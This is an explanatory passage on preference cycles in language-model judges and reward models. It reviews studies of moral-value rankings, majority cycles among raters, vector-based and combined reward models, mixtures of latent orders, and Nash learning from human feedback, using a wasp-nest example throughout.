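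### Whether a judge already has a stable order

Without instructions, a judge might still rank attributes in an order of its own. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this for moral values in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. In one scene, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, a woman sprays graffiti on courthouse steps. Each scene shows a violation of one of seven principles, such as care for others' physical well-being, fairness, loyalty or respect for authority.

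Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote out each pair at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read each model's probability for each option from its first word of output, so the models could not reason before answering.

A set passed if a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. One cycle among a set's 35 triples was enough to fail, and a model choosing at random would pass about once in 400 attempts. Only eight sets passed when the model also had to give the higher-ranked principle a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in six.

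The rankings were also unstable. Swapping the two scenes in each pair changed the ranking, or the triples that broke it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation with the scenes in one order and as the second least bad with them swapped. A judge can therefore be transitive within each presentation order and still apply a different priority order in each.

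Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. A developer who looked only at averages might wrongly conclude that the model has a stable order of values.

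People also rated the physical harms as worse than the disloyal acts at every level, so a model that puts physical harm first may be responding to the severity of the particular scenes and not to the principles. This doesn't affect the transitivity test, which only checks whether some ranking fits the model's choices. The models had no instructions about which principle comes first, so the results don't show how well they would follow an order given in the prompt.

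### What a direct test would need

None of these studies compared a judge's cycles with and without a fixed priority order. The checklist experiment comes closest, but its checklists did not rank the questions. These studies therefore don't show whether a priority order in the prompt reduces a model judge's cycles, or by how much.

A direct test would run the same judge twice on the same answers and criteria, adding the priority order only the second time. The researchers would show every pair in both presentation orders and report ties separately from full cycles. They would also need many near-ties, because contradictions can be rare. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo produced only 23 contradictions in 805 triples when near-even verdicts did not count as ties. Even if a priority order halved that number, the drop could be hard to distinguish from chance.

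The test would also have to measure more than cycles. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge that ranked the answers at random and then stuck to that ranking would form no cycles. In their tests of three small models, Llama formed the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the comparisons were repeated. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the judge gives the same verdicts a second time, and whether each verdict follows the highest-priority attribute on which the two answers differ.

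## Reward models that represent cycles instead of removing them

Guideline writers who use a fixed priority order treat preference cycles as a fault to remove. Some researchers argue instead that cycles carry information about what people want, and that reward models should represent them. Their argument is strongest for cycles that arise between raters, because these can occur even when every rater follows the same order exactly.

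### Majority cycles when everyone puts safety first

Suppose three raters compare the wasp-nest answers again. Answer A tells the user to call a professional, B gives full instructions but wrongly claims they always work, and C is frank about what works but leaves out protective clothing. All three raters put safety first, but each understands it differently:

| Rater | What "safer" means to the rater | Order |
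|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following the answer involves less danger | A, B, C |
| 2 | People who tackle the nest themselves get more help | B, C, A |
| 3 | The answer creates less false confidence | C, A, B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority votes form a cycle. Safety decides every comparison, so the rest of the list has no effect. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed disagreed about safety in much the same way.

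The guideline writers could define safety more narrowly, or the developers could average the raters' grades. If each rater gives the three answers a 3, a 2 and a 1, every answer averages 2, and honesty then determines the order, which is C, A, B. This removes the cycle, but the averages don't distinguish the raters' disagreement from a case where all three found the answers equally safe.

No reward model can match all the majority votes if they form a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved this and also estimated how likely such cycles are. For three answers, they drew at random the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings. About 6% of these hypothetical populations had a majority cycle.

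The figure is similar for a small panel. If three raters each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible outcomes (5.6%) are majority cycles. Nine answers contain 84 sets of three, so three random rankings would produce between four and five cycles on average. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows.

Real raters don't rank at random, so these figures are not estimates of how often cycles occur in annotation data. But the researchers also prove the result for raters who tend to put better answers first, provided the differences in quality stay within a fixed range. Answers that a developer keeps sampling from the same language model would meet this condition.

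There is sometimes a best answer even when majority preferences contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth answer to each of them. Any method that picks the fourth answer can ignore the cycle.

The usual reward model can also fail to score a majority winner highest when there is no cycle. In another of their examples, two of five raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C only six, so a Bradley-Terry model scores A highest.

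### Answers as vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a reward model that can represent cycles, the General Preference Model, which they first posted in October 2024. It gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, x and y, and the preference score of A over B is

s(A, B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

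If s is the score for A against B, the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the score, a property called antisymmetry, so if A has a 70% chance of beating B, B always has a 30% chance of beating A. A model judge, by contrast, may change its verdict when the answers swap places.

Three answers form a cycle if their vectors are evenly spaced around a circle:

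| Answer | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The score is 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the first answer in each pair has a 70% chance of winning. If y is 1 for every answer instead, the formula becomes x(A) − x(B), which is the Bradley-Terry model with x as each answer's score.

The General Preference Model represents each answer as a list of numbers. If the list is long enough, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences, including cycles, and it processes each answer only once. A model that reads two answers together can also represent cycles, but it would have to read 36 pairs to compare nine answers.

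To test the model, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of answers that would form a cycle if the deciding attribute could change from pair to pair, then labelled each pair by the chosen attribute. In their example, honesty decides that A beats B and that C beats A, while helpfulness decides that B beats C. A fixed order that put honesty first would prevent this cycle, because C would also beat B.

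| Attributes in the cycle | Bradley-Terry accuracy | General Preference Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with random guessing. But any model that gives each answer one score must get at least one pair wrong in each cycle of three, so its accuracy can be at most 67% if all the pairs count equally. The Bradley-Terry model came close to that limit on three of the four sets.

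The perfect scores confirm that the new model can represent cycles, but not that it can predict them for new prompts. Each set had only 216 to 363 examples, the researchers trained on them 50 times, and the test used different pairs from the same dataset. The constructed cycles also don't show how common natural ones are, because the researchers chose the answers and the attribute that would decide each pair.

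Zhang and colleagues also give two examples of what they consider cycles under unchanged criteria. In one, the user asks about the Mississippi Arts Center. Answer A mixes in details about other institutions, B describes the right institution but makes serious errors, and C thoroughly describes a different museum. They suggest that A beats B on accuracy, that some evaluators prefer B to C because it covers the right institution, and that others prefer C to A because it is thorough. Both the reasons and the evaluators change from pair to pair. UltraFeedback's ratings put C above B on three of the four attributes, so they give little support to the claim that B beats C.

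### Whether representing cycles improves the reward model

The best version of the General Preference Model scored 82.3% on RewardBench when built on Gemma-2B, a small language model, compared with 74.9% for a Bradley-Terry model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. RewardBench does not test for cycles, so these gains are not direct evidence that the General Preference Model handles cycles better.

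The large gain with Gemma-2B also shrank when another team repeated the comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, posted in May 2026, reports scores of 79.8% for the Bradley-Terry model and 81.0% for the General Preference Model. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from an unusually weak Bradley-Terry model.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of reward model to train a language model. After three rounds with Gemma-2B reward models and their own training method, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the language model's answers to a baseline's 48.3% of the time with the General Preference Model and 44.2% with Bradley-Terry. But the General Preference Model version's answers were also 20% longer. After an adjustment for length, the Bradley-Terry version did better, with 42.2% against 37.7%. The researchers suggest that the General Preference Model may better capture the value of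 comprehensive answers, though it may also just reward length more.

### A ranking with cycles inside it

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* expects preferences to follow a hierarchy for general qualities such as safety and truthfulness, and to form cycles for stylistic qualities such as brevity. It compares this to the board game Stratego, where higher-ranked pieces usually beat lower-ranked ones, but a marshal beats a miner, a miner defuses a mine, and a mine destroys a marshal.

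They argue that the General Preference Model struggles to represent both a cycle and an answer that beats every member of it. When the model represents each answer with two numbers, an answer can beat only those within the half circle ahead of it. The members of a cycle can't all fit within half a circle, so no answer can beat all of them. With more numbers per answer, the model can represent a winner above some cycles, but for any fixed number there are cycles where this is impossible.

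Their own model adds an ordinary score r to the vectors:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A over B

Suppose A, B and C, the three answers on the circle, each have an r of 0, and a fourth answer, D, has an r of 3. In the simplest version, the cyclic score lies between −1 and 1, so D leads each of the others by at least 2. D then has at least an 88% chance of beating each of them, while A, B and C still form a cycle.

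The researchers tested this with four answers from UltraFeedback, three in a constructed cycle and a fourth that beat them all on the chosen attributes. Accuracy first rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer. This let them judge three of the six pairs correctly, and guessing gets half of the rest right. The combined model passed this stage faster than the General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number version of the General Preference Model never learned the cycle.

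A fixed order of the chosen attributes would have put the same answer first, because that answer was better on all of them. The cycle affects only the ranking of the other three.

On RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick the best of four answers in most of the tasks, the combined model did slightly better than the others:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best General Preference Model | Best combined model |
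|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The researchers also point to better results on the benchmark's "Ties" section, where each question has several equally valid answers. But the percentages fit a test of 102 questions, and if that was its size, the combined model beat its best rival by a single question with each base model.

These results don't test the idea that safety is transitive and style is cyclic, because the researchers didn't look for cycles in each attribute separately. The trained model also doesn't cleanly separate the ranking from the cyclic part. If the cyclic part contains no ranking, its vectors should average zero, but they averaged (0.13, −0.51) in the version the researchers checked. The cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ranking.

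Training a language model with the combined reward model worked best when the ranking was emphasised early. The best schedule gave the cyclic part no weight in the first of three rounds, 29% of its usual weight in the second and 42% in the third, and gave the ranking extra weight throughout. With the Llama reward model, this produced a length-adjusted win rate of 41.9%. Keeping both parts at their usual weight gave 40.6%, about the same as a plain Bradley-Terry model, and emphasising the cyclic part early gave 38.7%. With the Gemma reward model, the gain over Bradley-Terry was larger, from 40.1% to 44.8%.

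If the hypothesis is right, guidelines need a fixed order only for the top attributes. Raters could put safety and truthfulness first, then compare style however they liked. Cycles could then form only among answers with equal grades on the top attributes, where choosing the wrong one does less harm. NVIDIA's raters disagreed more about formatting and length than about errors. This fits the idea that style is harder to put in a single order, though disagreement between raters does not always produce a cycle.

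### Cycles as a mixture of orders

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose a different explanation for cycles in language models' choices, in which a model has several transitive orders and uses one or another each time it answers. Similarly, the wasp-nest raters each had a consistent order but together produced a cycle.

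Seven open-weight models completed four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two US cities has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each model compared every pair many times, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation. In the car task, some of GPT-OSS 20B's preferences formed a cycle. It would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

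The researchers then tested whether one order plus random error could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the rate at which A beats C should be at least as high as both of the other rates. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 80% of the time. This test is stricter than counting cycles, because a rate of 75% would fail it without creating a cycle.

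To allow for chance, Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which a single order was correct. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real choices broke the rule by more than the simulated ones did. This remained true when the researchers held the prompt and the presentation order fixed.

They then fitted a mixture of up to five orders, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, weight and rate of random choices. The table gives the effective number of orders for four of the models. This number is 1 if a single order has all the weight and 2 if two orders share it equally.

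| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |

The highest figures are uncertain because the method recovered up to four orders well in tests on artificial data but became less reliable with five. The fits for DeepSeek and OLMo on jokes also did not converge properly.

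The researchers checked the mixture by hiding all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs and predicting them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single order did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas. But a mixture doesn't explain every violation. OLMo's choices about half-lives broke the rule by some of the largest margins in the study, yet the method found only one order. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated errors across items could look like several orders.

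Even when a model has several orders, they don't necessarily reflect different values. DeepSeek ranked Denver third by population in two of its orders, which together had 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main one. Denver is 19th. There is no reason for a reward model to preserve a cycle caused by factual errors like these.

The moral dilemmas are better evidence for the view that cycles carry information. Applied to human choices, the method assigned 59% of the weight to an order that protected children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protected law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and 15% to a third. A single average ranking would hide this disagreement. Each of the separate orders is transitive, so a developer could train on whichever one they chose.

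### The case for choosing an order anyway

Someone who prefers a fixed order can accept all of this and reply that the developer must still choose how the language model behaves. A reward model can represent the wasp-nest cycle correctly without determining which answer the language model should give. Under Zhang and colleagues' training method, for example, an answer becomes more likely if it scores well on average against the other answers sampled. If the three answers form an even cycle and appear equally often, all their averages are zero, so training on these preferences doesn't favor any of them.

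Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, determines how a model should answer when preferences form a cycle. It treats training as a game between two language models in which each is rewarded for giving the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by majority, the best strategy is always to give that answer. If no answer does, and there are no exact ties, the best strategy is to choose at random among at least three answers. They see this random choice as a way to preserve minority preferences, especially on questions of opinion.

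In the wasp nest example, each user would have a one-in-three chance of getting each answer. That may suit a request for a joke, but it is harder to defend when one answer leaves out protective clothing. The developer is as responsible for a policy of choosing at random as for a fixed order.

The proportions can be hard to explain, too. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The best strategy is then to give C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each, because each answer's share depends on how strongly people prefer one of the other two answers to the other. A Bradley-Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would rank A first.

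An explicit order is easier to inspect and dispute than a vector. If a guideline puts safety before helpfulness, anyone who objects to a verdict can ask which attribute decided it, then challenge the grade or the attribute's place on the list. The numbers in a vector aren't labeled by attribute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different parts of the vector may capture helpfulness, correctness or style, but the training doesn't require this.

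However, the written order has to be specific enough to dispute. If the guideline listed only "safety first", the three wasp-nest raters would still disagree about whether to worry more about people who follow the instructions or people who act without any.
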